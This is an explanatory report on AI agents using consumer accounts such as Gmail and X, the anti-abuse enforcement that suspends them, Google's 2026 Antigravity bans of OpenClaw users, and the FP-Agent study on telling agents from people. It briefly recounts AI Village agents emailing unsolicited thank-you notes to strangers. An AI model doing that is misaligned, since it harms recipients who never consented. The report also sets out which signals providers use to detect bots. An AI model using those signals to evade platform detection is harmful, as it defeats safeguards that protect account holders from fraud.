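# AI agents on consumer accounts and the platforms' anti-abuse enforcement

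## How do AI agents come to use accounts made for people?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions over many steps, such as sending mail or using websites, with little human input. Many agents work through consumer accounts, such as a Gmail address, a GitHub login or a Facebook profile, on services that companies offer to the general public under standard terms. The company that runs the service (the provider) uses checks, limits, suspensions and bans against spam, fraud, hijacking and fake accounts. Much of this anti-abuse enforcement treats a program operating a personal account as a sign of possible abuse, but people now have agents operate such accounts for ordinary reasons.

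In August 2026, for instance, Tom Zarebczan had Grok Bot, an agent from the makers of the Grok chatbot, open a Gmail account for testing an app. Google disabled the account on 21 August, giving in its notice the possible reason that a computer program or bot had created it. Perera relays Zarebczan's X post about this in *How to Give Grok Bot Email Without Getting Banned by Google*, and has an interest in the matter as a writer for AgentMail, a company that sells mailboxes for agents. But the outcome fits Google's published rules, since its help page *Your account is disabled* lists the use of bots to create fake accounts among the common reasons for losing one.

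### Why agents need these accounts

Zarebczan's agent went to Gmail for much the same reason a person would. Most online services offer one way in, a web page or an app with a login. Some also have an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that lets one program call another, but the provider decides what the commands cover and who may use them. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, an economic analysis of who should control agents' use of accounts, point out that platforms could long assume that the account holder, the person or organisation that accepted the terms and answers for the account, was also operating it. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, say this changed in late 2025, when programs became good at operating the page itself, and argue that access, more than skill, now limits what agents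 can do.

Interfaces for agents are coming. *Google Requires AI Agents to Use MCP for Gmail Data in 2027* (Touil, 2026) reports that from 1 February 2027 agents must access Gmail data through Google's own servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. For other tasks, such as buying from a shop or an airline, agents mostly still use web pages designed for people.

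Email matters more than the other accounts because it is used to open and recover them. When a person signs up for a service, it typically sends a link or code to an email address or phone number for confirmation, and later sends password resets to the same place. Whoever controls the mailbox can therefore open new accounts and get back into old ones. A Google account also lets its holder log in to other companies' sites through Sign in with Google, which stops working if Google disables the account. An agent that works on ten sites needs a mailbox first, and may lose access to all ten if it loses the mailbox. Mail providers may also require an existing phone number or email address. Proton's *Human verification* describes how the Swiss mail company may send a code to one of these before it opens an account, so an agent that has neither may need to use a person's.

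### Four arrangements

An agent can gain access to an account in four ways. In the table, "operator" means the person or organisation that runs the agent, whether or not they hold the account.

| Arrangement | Who accepted the terms | What the provider can see | Who can revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's logged-in session | The user | The user's own login, with no dependable mark on the agent's actions | The user, by stopping the agent or ending the session; the provider, by locking the account |
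| An OAuth token | The user for the account, the program's developer for the interface | Which registered program is calling, for which user, with which permissions | The user, by cancelling that token alone; the provider, by cancelling the token or cutting off the developer |
| A machine account | The human who registered it | A separate account that only the program uses, though the provider may not know this | The responsible human or an administrator; the provider |
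| A self-registered account | No human directly: the agent clicked "accept" | A new account, perhaps with no identifiable person behind it | The provider; the operator only with the password or recovery details |

The logged-in session and the OAuth token are both forms of delegated access, in which an agent uses a person's account with that person's permission. In Zhang and Xu's view, the agent exercises the account holder's existing rights, within the same limits, until the holder withdraws permission, and it claims no right of its own against the platform.

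In a logged-in session, the agent works inside a browser where the user has already signed in. Much of the appeal of this method is that it needs no cooperation from the provider. The agent can reach whatever the user can reach, but the provider does not limit it to particular parts of the account. An agent that should only read mail can therefore also send it, unless the agent's own software prevents this.

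OAuth is a standard procedure for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program sends the user to the provider's own page, where the user signs in and sees the permissions the program is requesting. If the user agrees, the provider issues a token, a string of characters tied to that program, user and set of permissions. The program attaches the token to each request, and the provider checks it before responding. The user can later cancel the token without affecting the rest of the account. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues), a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave, gives the example of read-only access to a Google Calendar, which lets an agent look up a meeting but not move it.

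A provider can learn more from a token than from a browser session, though perhaps less than one would expect. The token identifies the program that registered for it, which may not be the program the user is connecting. When a Grok Bot user connects the bot to AgentMail, the authorisation screen shows the name of Cursor, a coding tool, because Grok Bot uses Cursor's plugin system. Perera also describes Grok Bot's Gmail plugin as a single connection shared by all of one user's bots, so a sales bot and a support bot write from the same address with the same permissions, and one bot's mistake counts against both. Providers can also suspend the developer's cloud project, which is separate from locking the mailbox. In a forum thread, *Google Cloud suspension for “abusive activity” while using n8n (Gmail API only)*, a user of the automation tool n8n reports that Google suspended the project behind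 an email workflow.

A machine account is one that a human registers for a program and stays responsible for. AI Village, a project in which the public watches frontier models pursue open-ended goals, closely fits this description. From April to December 2025, its team gave each agent a computer, internet access and a Google Workspace, the paid version of Google's office services. This kept the agents' mail separate from anyone's personal mail, so the team could in principle close an agent's account without losing anything private. Still, the programmer Simon Willison found that the agents sent mail through the regular Gmail page, as a person would. In one log, an agent filled in the recipient and subject, but its session ended before it could type the message.

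Accounts that agents register by themselves are the least clear case, and good examples are scarce. Whether an agent's click on "accept" binds anybody is a question of contract law. If the agent picked the password and no human's phone number is on file, the operator may also be unable to recover or close the account. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues encouraged their agents to set up their own ProtonMail addresses, and found that this took "significant human assistance". According to the appendix, an agent named Ash searched for mail providers and chose one jointly with the researchers, but could not complete the registration until they stepped in. The result was closer to a machine account than to one an agent had registered by itself. That was in February 2026, and agents have improved a good deal since; Zarebczan's agent did open an account. Even Moltbook, a social network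 supposedly for agents only, requires humans to create and verify their bots' accounts, according to an MIT Technology Review article that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *On Moltbook*.

### The stages of enforcement

Providers respond to suspected abuse with increasingly severe steps, though they can skip several at once. The first step is a check at sign-up. Proton asks new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, or to enter a code sent by email or SMS. It stores only a cryptographic hash of the email address or phone number, a scrambled version that lets Proton detect repeated use.

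Once the account exists, the provider can score each login for risk by comparing it with the behavior it expects from the holder, who normally never sees the score. It lets low-risk logins through and challenges suspicious ones, for example with a puzzle or a code sent to the holder's phone. Even an agent with the holder's full permission can get stuck at the code, because it doesn't have the phone. The score can also depend on the machine. In *Grok Bot X login lock, limit not lifting*, a Grok Bot user, dreams1, reported that X kept refusing the login on the agent's cloud computer for more than a day while the same account opened normally on the user's own devices.

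Rate limits are the mildest penalty because they expire. Google temporarily suspends a Gmail account that makes too many server requests, usually for an hour and at most for 24. It also limits outgoing mail, according to Perera, to 500 messages a day for free Gmail and 2,000 for Workspace. A person seldom gets near either limit, but an agent that answers customers all night might.

The provider can then restrict a single service or suspend the whole account, which is far worse for the holder. Google reserves the right to do either when someone breaks the rules of one product. In February 2026 it cut off users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, from Antigravity, its AI coding tool. Some of them said they had lost their entire Google accounts. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on a notice to one such user, in which Google cited a policy violation without mentioning OpenClaw. The blogger DeepakNess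 repeated a story from someone who said they had lost everything after only connecting Gmail to OpenClaw. Both cases rely on users' own reports, and neither establishes that the agent was the cause.

Google has since narrowed the penalty. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reported on 1 December that, under new terms, users who break Antigravity's rules lose access only to Antigravity. The change followed an uproar over Noah, a developer whose whole account Google had disabled in late November. The new terms would not have helped Noah, however, because they don't prevent security flags. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Google blamed the suspension on its anti-hijacking systems and called it a mistake. It was thus a false positive, a legitimate account that an automated system flags as abusive. Such a flag can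 still shut a person out of Gmail, Drive, Photos and every site they sign in to through Google.

A holder can then appeal. For some violations, Google reviews at most two appeals. It may let the holder download data in the meantime, but it can refuse in certain cases, such as account hijacking. Google's *Account disabled for suspicious activity* directs Workspace users to their administrator, who can restore access. Holders of personal Gmail accounts have no administrator and must use the appeal form. In the developer-forum thread *My gmail account was blocked*, one person, who suspected that their app's use of Gmail had caused the block, got the mailbox back after a support ticket. Another was still locked out after a failed appeal.

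Deletion is the last stage, and it is slow. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*, Google's notice to Noah said it would consider deleting the account from 24 October 2027, almost eleven months away. Such a delay gives an agent's operator time to contest the decision, but it does not immediately restore a working mailbox.

### What providers are trying to protect

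Enforcement has three aims, and each affects agents differently. One is to protect account holders from hijackers. IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) reported that Google compares its monitoring to the way banks watch for fraud and concedes that it occasionally flags the wrong account. Delegated access is difficult for any such system to handle because a thief and an authorized agent both use the holder's credentials, and the permission that distinguishes them may exist only between the user and the agent.

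Another aim of enforcement is to protect other people from spam and fraud. The account holder's permission is no defence, because the people at risk never gave any. When the AI Village team asked its agents to perform acts of kindness, they sent thank-you emails to strangers, some of whom took them for spam. AI Village afterwards told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. Companies that serve agents also have to police them, because spam can disrupt email for other customers. AgentMail, an email service built for agents, sends its mail through Amazon Web Services. On 19 August 2026 a small number of spammers got past AgentMail's limits, and customers could not send mail through the affected service for about eight hours, according to AgentMail's *Outbound email disruption on August 19, 2026* (2026).

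Providers also protect their own capacity and revenue. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* describes how the OpenClaw users whom Google cut off from Antigravity had used OAuth logins to access Gemini models at a subsidised price, and how the extra load degraded the service. Even an honest, authorised agent can cost more to serve than its user pays. VentureBeat read the episode more sceptically, as a sign that AI companies now favour their own integrated products, where they keep all the usage data and subscription income. Both readings can be right. Zhang and Xu observe that the same technical restriction can keep a platform safe and keep rivals out. An account holder who receives a notice citing only "policy" has little way to find out which purpose the restriction served.

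## Which features of an agent's activity trigger a suspension?

Providers do not publish a full list of the signals that trigger a suspension, presumably because spammers would use it to avoid detection. Google and X publish some numerical limits and describe other signals in general terms. The other evidence is mostly short suspension notices and the guesses of the people who received them. These people have often changed several things in the same week, such as the device, the network and the software, and cannot tell which change was responsible.

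### Sign-up

At sign-up a provider has no past behaviour to judge by, so it asks for something that is hard to obtain in bulk. According to Google's *Verify your account*, Google sometimes requires a phone number to confirm that the applicant is a real person. Google also limits how many accounts one number can create and how often it can be used for verification, but the page gives no figures. A code sent to a phone proves only that somebody had the phone at that moment, but requiring one makes bulk registration expensive, because a spammer who wants ten thousand accounts needs many numbers. An operator who uses the office phone to register a separate account for each of a dozen agents could reach the same limit without intending any abuse.

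Google also disables new accounts that it thinks a program created, the reason it suggested to Zarebczan. People who opened their accounts themselves report the same notice. In *Antigravity cannot be used due to too many failed login attempts*, Orient_Dijital described losing a new Gmail account just after buying a subscription to Google's coding tool. Another user in the thread had the same trouble and got a notice that a bot or computer program might have created the account. This user had verified the account with a phone number already in use on a Workspace account, and had seen a quota-exceeded error code during login. Either could explain the block, as could an expensive purchase by a new account, which might look like card fraud. Google approved the user's appeal, but the account still seemed to be disabled, with the same phone-verification error as before.

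### Login

In its guidance on security challenges, Google calls a sign-in suspicious when it falls outside the user's normal pattern, for example if it comes from an unusual location or in a manner associated with abuse. An agent on a rented cloud computer may sign in from a different device, location and network than its user.

The network matters because every connection has an IP address, a number that usually shows whether the connection comes from a home, a phone company or a data centre. A data-centre address can suggest automation, since few people read their mail from one. Pattison and colleagues list IP reputation among the older signs of automation, along with the browser's description of itself, traces of a browser running without a visible window, and request rates too high for a person.

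Google's *About admin alerts for suspicious login activity* warns administrators that even Google's own Mail Fetcher, which imports messages from one Gmail account into another, may trigger a suspicious-login alert because it connects through Google's servers. The user requested the import, but the connection doesn't come from the user's usual location. The X user dreams1, whose login failed on the agent's cloud computer but worked at home, may have had a similar problem, though X never confirmed the reason.

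Even after a successful login, Google may ask the user to prove their identity again if it considers the session risky and the user attempts a sensitive action, such as changing the recovery phone number, downloading the account's data or allowing an app to access Google data. That last action is how a person gives an agent an OAuth token. A user who fails the challenge keeps the account but cannot complete the action. Google then suggests trying again from a familiar device or location, and it does not accept a phone or security key that the user added less than seven days earlier. A person who sets up a new computer for an agent and connects all their accounts the same afternoon could easily be blocked at this step.

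It is less clear whether suddenly reviving a dormant account counts against it. Workalizer's *Google Workspace Login Challenges* describes a user who faced a login challenge on returning to a business mailbox after six months, but the user was also on a new device and in a different country. Google's guidance mentions unfamiliar locations but not inactivity.

Interseller, whose software works through its customers' Gmail accounts, warns in *Google account disabled* that Google may temporarily disable an account if the software is running while the person seldom uses the mailbox. This would be a problem for anyone with an email agent, since people use these agents so they can open the mailbox less. But the page is old and gives no evidence, and Google does not list this pattern among its common reasons for disabling accounts.

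### Volume, timing and repetition

Volume is the best-documented signal. The Gmail figures below apply to Workspace, and the X post limits to accounts without a paid subscription.

| Activity | Published limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail: messages sent | 2,000 a day; 500 on a trial account | No new messages for up to 24 hours |
| Gmail: recipients | 10,000 a day, at most 3,000 outside the organisation | No new messages for up to 24 hours |
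| Gmail: requests to the server | No figure | Temporary suspension, typically for an hour |
| X: posts | 50 original posts and 200 replies a day | Error message until the period ends |
| X: direct messages | 500 a day | Error message until the period ends |
| X: new follows | 400 a day | Error message |

Google counts recipients as well as messages toward an account's sending limits, so five emails to ten people each count as fifty recipients. It also counts mail sent by anyone the user has given delegated access to the mailbox. An agent and its user therefore share the same limits, and if the agent reaches one overnight, the user can't send email in the morning. The user can still receive mail and read what the agent sent. An account that sends spam may permanently lose the ability to send.

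Newer customers have lower limits, including operators who set up a new Workspace for an agent. A trial account's limit rises only after the customer has moved to a paid plan and paid at least $100, and the increase can then take up to 75 days.

Google lists several likely causes of a suspension, including mail programs that check for messages too often, browser extensions, connected third-party apps, and accounts open on many devices. It does not publish the number of server requests that triggers a suspension, but it advises checking for new mail about once every 15 minutes. An agent that checks every minute through a browser extension, on an account also open on two phones, combines several of these causes.

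Roboin Blog (2026) reported in May that X had lowered its post limit for unverified accounts from 2,400 a day, while X Premium subscribers kept the old limit. X counts actions from its website, apps and API together, and divides the daily limit into smaller limits for half-hour or similar periods. An account can therefore hit a limit by posting many times in a short period, even if its total for the day is low.

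Other rules concern repetition and whether the recipient wanted the message. X's *Automation rules* forbid near-identical posts, on one account or across several, and automatic replies to people just because they used a keyword. A program may reply once per interaction, and only to someone who has shown that they want to hear from it. Google advises against sending content to strangers or to many people at once. An agent can break rules like these at very low volume. Thirty thank-you notes like those AI Village's agents sent would be far below Gmail's daily limit, but they would still be similarly worded messages to strangers.

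### Links between accounts

A spammer who loses one account usually has others, so providers look for accounts run by the same person. Google lets a person have several accounts, such as one for home and one for work, but prohibits using them to get around its policies. Neither Google nor X publishes the signals it uses to link accounts. Google limits how many accounts can use the same phone number, which implies that it tracks shared numbers. Users often guess that sharing a network also links accounts.

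In a forum thread for the backup program Duplicati, *Google account blocking (Need help understanding the problem)*, a user described opening a separate Google account for automatic daily backups. The files were encrypted, and the user always connected through a VPN, which routes many customers' traffic through shared addresses. Google blocked the account after three days. In its notice, Google linked the account to "numerous other accounts" that violated its policies and suggested that a bot might have created it. The appeal failed. The VPN is a plausible cause, since other customers at the same address may have been abusing Google, but the user could only guess. The backups were run by a scheduled program of a kind that people have used for decades, with no AI agent involved.

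Links between accounts help providers find organised abuse. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) reported that X had identified some 200,000 connected accounts, about 200 of which were posting anti-AI content. Many of the others might have looked harmless if X had judged them individually.

A visible link between accounts can also be a liability for an honest operator. X's *Developer Guidelines* require an automated account to carry a label, name its operator in the profile and link to an account that a human manages. Anyone can then see who is responsible for the bot, but X can also see which other account to suspend if it takes action against the bot.

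### X's demand for a human at the screen

In February 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, warned that "if a human is not tapping on the screen", X would probably suspend the account and all associated accounts, including those of people who were only experimenting. Social Media Today also quoted Bier's advice to hold off on connecting bots for now, or to use the official API if it was critical. Bier added that X intended to support legitimate agents, but that doing so properly would take time.

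X allows a program that posts the weather every morning, although the warning, taken literally, would cover it. Under its written rules, updated in April, X permits many kinds of automated posting through the API, requires its prior written approval for AI-generated replies, and threatens permanent suspension for automation outside the API, such as a script that operates the website. So an agent working in its user's logged-in browser risks suspension even if its posts are sensible, while a scheduled program with API access may be fine with nobody at the screen.

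X followed the warning with a series of purges. Roboin Blog's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026) dated one to about 3 April and quoted Bier's figure of 208 bots suspended per minute, or roughly 300,000 a day at that pace. X introduced the lower post limit in May, while Bier was promoting the "Iron Slopdome" campaign against AI-generated reply spam. In July X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. Search Engine Journal quoted Bier as saying that using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop" went against X's mission. This test is looser than the one in February, because an agent that posts a reply after its user approves the text has a human in the loop even though nobody is tapping the screen.

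The number of accounts removed does not show how many belonged to people. In May PiunikaWeb (2026) collected complaints from long-standing, very active users whom X had told that their posts looked automated. PiunikaWeb also reported another round of complaints, in which users described vague notices, instant rejections of appeals and emails announcing a restored account that stayed locked. One said that X had suspended an account with 249,000 followers for more than four months. These complaints on Reddit suggest that heavy posting by a person can resemble automation, but they can't establish an error rate, and some of the people complaining may well have been spamming.

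Bier left X in August (Bell, 2026, *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining*). The campaign continued, but in October X introduced a gentler step for accounts whose activity suggests a bot. X can now ask the user for a selfie video or for Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint checks. Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, reported that users would soon also have the option of waving a hand at the camera. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) also presented the test as part of X's effort against spam bots.

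For a person whom X has flagged by mistake, a selfie check is clearly better than suspension followed by an appeal. It is less useful for deciding what to do about agents, because a selfie shows that a human is available but doesn't show who wrote the account's recent posts. If an agent registered the account by itself, there may be nobody to take the selfie.

### Why a hijacker and an authorised agent look alike

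After a user logs in, a website stores a cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that saves the user from entering the password on every page. A thief who copies the cookie may be able to enter the account without logging in. Google (2022) cited this form of session hijacking as its reason for adding further identity checks to its administrator console. Pattison and colleagues note that some users deliberately give their cookies to an agent. In both cases, the provider receives a valid cookie from a machine on which the user never signed in.

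An agent's next actions can also look like a thief's. Suppose a user asks an agent to find and cancel old subscriptions. Within a few minutes, it searches the mailbox for receipts, requests password resets from eight companies, opens the emails as they arrive and logs in to each site. A thief looking for accounts worth stealing would do much the same. The only difference is that the agent has the user's permission, which the provider may never see.

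A code sent to the user's phone can distinguish the user's agent from a thief, provided the user is awake and paying attention. If not, the agent stops at the challenge. When a Workspace user fails or abandons a challenge, Google alerts the administrator that someone has the user's password, so an agent whose user doesn't respond can produce the same warning as a thief who abandons the challenge.

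Facebook's owner, Meta, has a stricter check for such cases. According to Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*, it may ask for a video selfie when it suspects that someone has accessed an account without permission, and the user can choose to have software compare the video with the account's photos. This comparison is more useful against account theft than X's test because it can check whether the person is the account's owner, not just whether a person is present. Neither test checks whether the person gave an agent permission.

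A provider that cannot tell whether a thief is using an account has reason to lock it first, since a thief can do lasting damage in minutes, while a wrongly locked account can, in principle, be reopened. Google's systems for protecting accounts from thieves suspended Noah by mistake.

### How well can software recognise an agent?

If a provider could tell that an agent was operating an account, it could ask the user about it instead of assuming the account had been stolen. The best public test of whether agents can be told apart from people is *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, May 2026), which compared seven browsing agents with 56 undergraduates on a purpose-built website. Five agents were commercial products (OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus), and two were open-source (Browser Use and Skyvern).

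Agents and students did the same three tasks. They booked a flight, shopped online, and read and answered a forum thread. Each agent made 1,000 runs in total, and the students contributed 546. A script on the site recorded two sets of features:

- 418 features of the browser and computer, such as screen size, fonts, time zone, plugins and number of processor cores
- 50 features of behaviour, such as the rhythm of typing, the distance and duration of scrolling, and the path of the mouse

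The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify which of the seven agents, or a human, had made each run. They trained it on 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of runs labelled "Manus" that really were Manus) with recall (the share of Manus runs it found). A perfect score is 1.

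| Features used | F1, same tasks in training and test | F1, tested on a task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour only | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The classifier did worst with the browser features because some agents run in an ordinary browser on the user's own computer. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude sometimes produced identical browser features, so the classifier mixed them up. Behaviour was much more revealing. Several agents filled in text all at once, pages tended to scroll in jumps, and the mouse pointer appeared at a button without crossing the screen. The students typed more slowly and far less evenly, and moved the mouse in continuous curves. The classifier reached nearly its full accuracy after about a minute of activity with both sets of features, but needed about three minutes with behaviour alone, by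 which time most agents had finished the task.

The near-perfect scores apply only to a small, fixed set of tasks and agents. When Wang and colleagues left one task out of the training, the behaviour-only score fell, to 0.63 in the worst case. A live platform has thousands of kinds of page, as well as agents that the classifier has never seen and was not designed to recognise as new. The human sample was also narrow. People who dictate, use a screen reader or let a password manager fill in forms may behave less like the students in it and more like the agents.

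The good result for both sets combined also calls for some caution. The students used their own computers, while the researchers ran the local agents on a handful of test machines, so the classifier could have partly learned to recognise those machines. Someone who installs an agent at home runs it on the same computer they use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people and agents may share browser features in practice, though none did in their data.

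ChatGPT Agent's browser features also changed during the study, and the researchers expect agents to become more humanlike. Their classifier was built to detect agents regardless of intent, so even a perfect score would not show whether the user had authorised the agent or whether the agent was sending spam.

The study also doesn't show what Google, Meta or X measure. The only commercial defence it tested was the free bot protection from Cloudflare, a company that many websites use to filter their traffic. With the settings against AI bots switched on, Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed the tasks. Manus was a declared agent, which means it told the sites it visited that it was automated. It was also in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Wang and colleagues think it was probably blocked because it had identified itself. If they are right, other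 developers have little reason to declare their agents, even though agents can now sign their requests to prove who they are.

### Why a small error rate can mean many wrong suspensions

Even a detector that is rarely wrong can cause many wrongful suspensions, because legitimate accounts vastly outnumber abusive ones.

A hypothetical service has 10 million accounts, of which 100,000 (1%) are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones, and the service suspends every account it flags. Agents then start running 198,000 (2%) of the legitimate accounts. The detector flags 20% of these because the agents log in from unfamiliar machines and work quickly. Its detection and error rates for all other accounts stay the same.

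| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts suspended | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| Legitimate accounts suspended, run by people | 9,900 | 9,702 |
| Legitimate accounts suspended, run by agents | 0 | 39,600 |
| Total suspended | 104,900 | 144,302 |
| Share of suspensions that are wrong | about 9% | about 34% |

Wrongful suspensions increase fivefold, although the detector is no worse at catching abusers or recognising people. The 2% of legitimate accounts run by agents receive 80% of the wrongful suspensions. A provider that tracks only how much abuse it catches would miss the increase. To notice it, the provider would have to review appeals carefully enough to identify the valid ones.

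The result depends heavily on the assumption that the detector flags 20% of agent-run accounts, for which there is no public figure. If it flagged 5%, about 17% of suspensions would be wrong. The provider could lower the rate by making the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more hijackers and spammers. It could avoid that trade-off by finding a way to recognise authorised agents.

The same arithmetic limits how much we can conclude from FP-Agent's perfect score. The score is based on a fifth of the student runs, which is only about 110. A classifier with no mistakes on 110 runs could still have a true error rate of up to about 2.7%, at the 95% confidence level. On the imaginary service, that rate would mean suspending some 267,000 legitimate accounts, nearly three times the number of abusers caught. To confirm a rate as low as 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 human runs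 without an error, preferably from people who are not all students at one university.

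## What happened when providers suspended accounts that agents used?

No provider publishes how many of its suspensions involve agents, so the evidence is a handful of cases that became public. They are not a representative sample, because someone who gets an account back by entering a code seldom writes about it, while a developer with a large following can reach millions of people in a weekend. Two cases at Google and one at Meta, all from 2026, are documented well enough to describe in full.

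### Google cuts off OpenClaw users

Subscribers to Google's AI Pro and AI Ultra plans can use Gemini models through Antigravity. They sign in with their Google accounts, and Antigravity attaches the resulting OAuth token to its requests. Google expects developers who want Gemini in other programs to use an API key, and it bills that usage separately. In early 2026 many subscribers instead let OpenClaw use their Antigravity login, so a flat fee of up to $250 a month covered the Gemini usage of an agent that could work day and night. The users had consented and the tokens were genuine, but Google had issued them for Antigravity, not OpenClaw.

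PiunikaWeb (2026) dated the first wave of complaints to about 12 to 14 February. Subscribers began to get error 403, the code a server returns when it refuses a request, and a notice that Google had disabled the service "in this account for violation of Terms of Service". They said they had received no warning or grace period.

Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity at Google DeepMind, explained the suspensions in an X post that VentureBeat reproduced. Mohan wrote that a "massive increase in malicious usage" had degraded the service and that Google had needed to shut these users off quickly. Mohan conceded that some of them had not known about the rule and said they would get a way back. The post went on to describe customers using the product in a way Google had not intended, and "malicious" is a strong word for that. Google accused them of overloading its servers and did not describe a security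 problem.

A day later, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that, according to Mohan, Google had blocked accounts whose activity came mostly from outside Antigravity, over 90% of it in many cases. Because this figure is a share of activity rather than a volume, a subscriber who buys the plan and tries it first in OpenClaw is at 100% after one request. This might explain why some forum users said they were suspended after very little use, including one who had spent a single day with OpenCode, another open-source coding agent, and one who had called Gemini from an outside program twice.

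The rule was public but vague. *Important Reminder*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes section 6 of the Antigravity terms, which prohibited disrupting the service and counted any use "in connection with products not provided by us" as disruption. Taken literally, this covers OpenClaw and much ordinary programming work. Google later added the use of OpenClaw with an Antigravity login to the terms as an example of a breach, which suggests that the original wording was not clear enough.

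VentureBeat pointed to OpenClaw's ties to a rival as another possible motive for Google. On 15 February OpenAI announced that it had hired Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator. The first errors appeared before that announcement, which makes this somewhat less likely to be the main reason. Anthropic had also blocked OpenCode from its own subscriptions in January. Steinberger called Google's action "pretty draconian" and said OpenClaw would drop support for Antigravity.

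#### How much did users lose?

Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that it had cut off access only to Antigravity and no other Google application. Some users replied that they had also lost Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, and PiunikaWeb took this as contradicting Mohan. One subscriber posted a more mundane explanation from Google's support staff, who said the suspension covered Gemini CLI and any other service that used the same private interface. The penalty was therefore wider than Google's public statements implied, but by this account it affected only the coding tools.

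Reports of people losing Gmail and the rest of their Google accounts are harder to settle. PiunikaWeb stated on 23 February that users were losing their entire accounts, including YouTube, but a day later described this as a claim that Google disputed. DeepakNess (2026), in *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw*, thought that most people had lost only Antigravity. Digital Watch mentions users who reported temporary disruption to Gmail and Workspace. Some users may have misread a notice that a service "has been disabled in this account" as saying that the account itself was disabled. But at least one user posted an email in which Google said the whole account was disabled. Google may have flagged that account for an unrelated reason in the same weeks, or its penalties may have gone further than it admitted. Nobody has published enough evidence to tell which.

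#### Getting back in

In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, Khoshbahar reported being without access to a $249 plan for three days and said the only recent change had been connecting OpenClaw. Google's forum staff recommended filing a bug report from inside Antigravity, which Khoshbahar could no longer open. Another person in the thread said that Google Cloud support had passed the case to Google One, which handles consumer subscriptions, and that Google One had passed it back. A third said a support worker had blamed a known firewall bug. One subscriber posted a reply from Google support that had taken three weeks to arrive. It confirmed that the offence was using the login in OpenClaw "for testing purposes", cited a "zero tolerance policy" and refused to lift the suspension.

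These are anecdotes from angry customers. They do agree that the support staff whom customers could reach had no power over the decision.

On 27 February Google's official Antigravity account on X welcomed back everyone the company had restricted for using third-party tools. This was a broader offer than Mohan's, and it came with a promise of clear steps for restoring access in future. Google's forum staff announced a "system-wide automated unban" in *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, where one user confirmed having access again. They posted the same message in *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*. A user there, doing conservation work for a non-profit, had corrected the offending setting the evening before being blocked, so Google was presumably acting on earlier traffic. It is unclear whether the "zero tolerance" refusal came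 before or after the unban.

Google kept the rule, and its FAQ now named OpenClaw, OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code as software that people could not use with an Antigravity login, and directed them to API keys. Users kept complaining about new suspensions, and some of their complaints show how an operator can break such a rule unintentionally. One user was running OpenClaw on Kimi, a Chinese model, when the program fell back to Antigravity because of a setting left over from an old test. In March, another claimed in *WARNING* that Gemini itself had recommended the prohibited tool that led to the ban.

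Other users denied any breach. In *Appeal Request*, a student subscriber whom Google suspended on 23 June said they had used only the official program. A user in *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity* blamed their suspension on an outdated version of Antigravity running on an old Mac. Both may be right, but suspended customers have a reason to deny a breach, and Google did not publish its side of either case.

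### Google disables a developer's account by mistake

Noah posted a screenshot of the disabled account on 28 November 2026, and millions of people saw it. He said that Antigravity required an identity check before he could use its models, and that the ban came while he was trying to complete the check. Sharma adds that this was a secondary account. *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) reports that Google wrote in the notice that someone appeared to have created or used the account along with several others to violate its policies, possibly with a computer program or bot.

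Developers who remembered what happened in February assumed that Antigravity was the cause. Steve Ruiz, the founder of the drawing tool tldraw, wrote that he was "terrified" to use a Gemini subscription. The programmer Steve Yegge said he wouldn't consider a Google model again for months. Morgan Linton said that someone banned from Claude or Codex loses a coding tool, whereas someone banned by Google can lose the email account that the rest of their life depends on.

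They were wrong about the cause. Google restored the account within a day, and Noah wrote that Antigravity had not been responsible. He had left the account unused for some time and then activated a gifted trial on it. Mohan confirmed that this combination had triggered the ban, and on 30 November Google said that the suspension had "nothing to do with AI usage". The case shows how much developers feared an agent-related ban, but it is not an example of one. Noah said Antigravity had not yet let him use its models, and there is no sign that an agent was operating the account.

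Noah probably learned the cause from Google, so his agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, the explanation fits the notice fairly well. A fraudster who collects free trials with a batch of old accounts would also reactivate each one and immediately claim the offer. Mohan's post also confirms something that Google's help pages leave unclear, which is that a long period of inactivity can count against an account, at least in combination with something else.

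Several developers suggested trying new Gemini models on a "burner" account, a spare one whose loss would not matter. This limits the damage from a ban but may make one more likely, because a rarely used account that starts a trial is close to what Google's system had just flagged.

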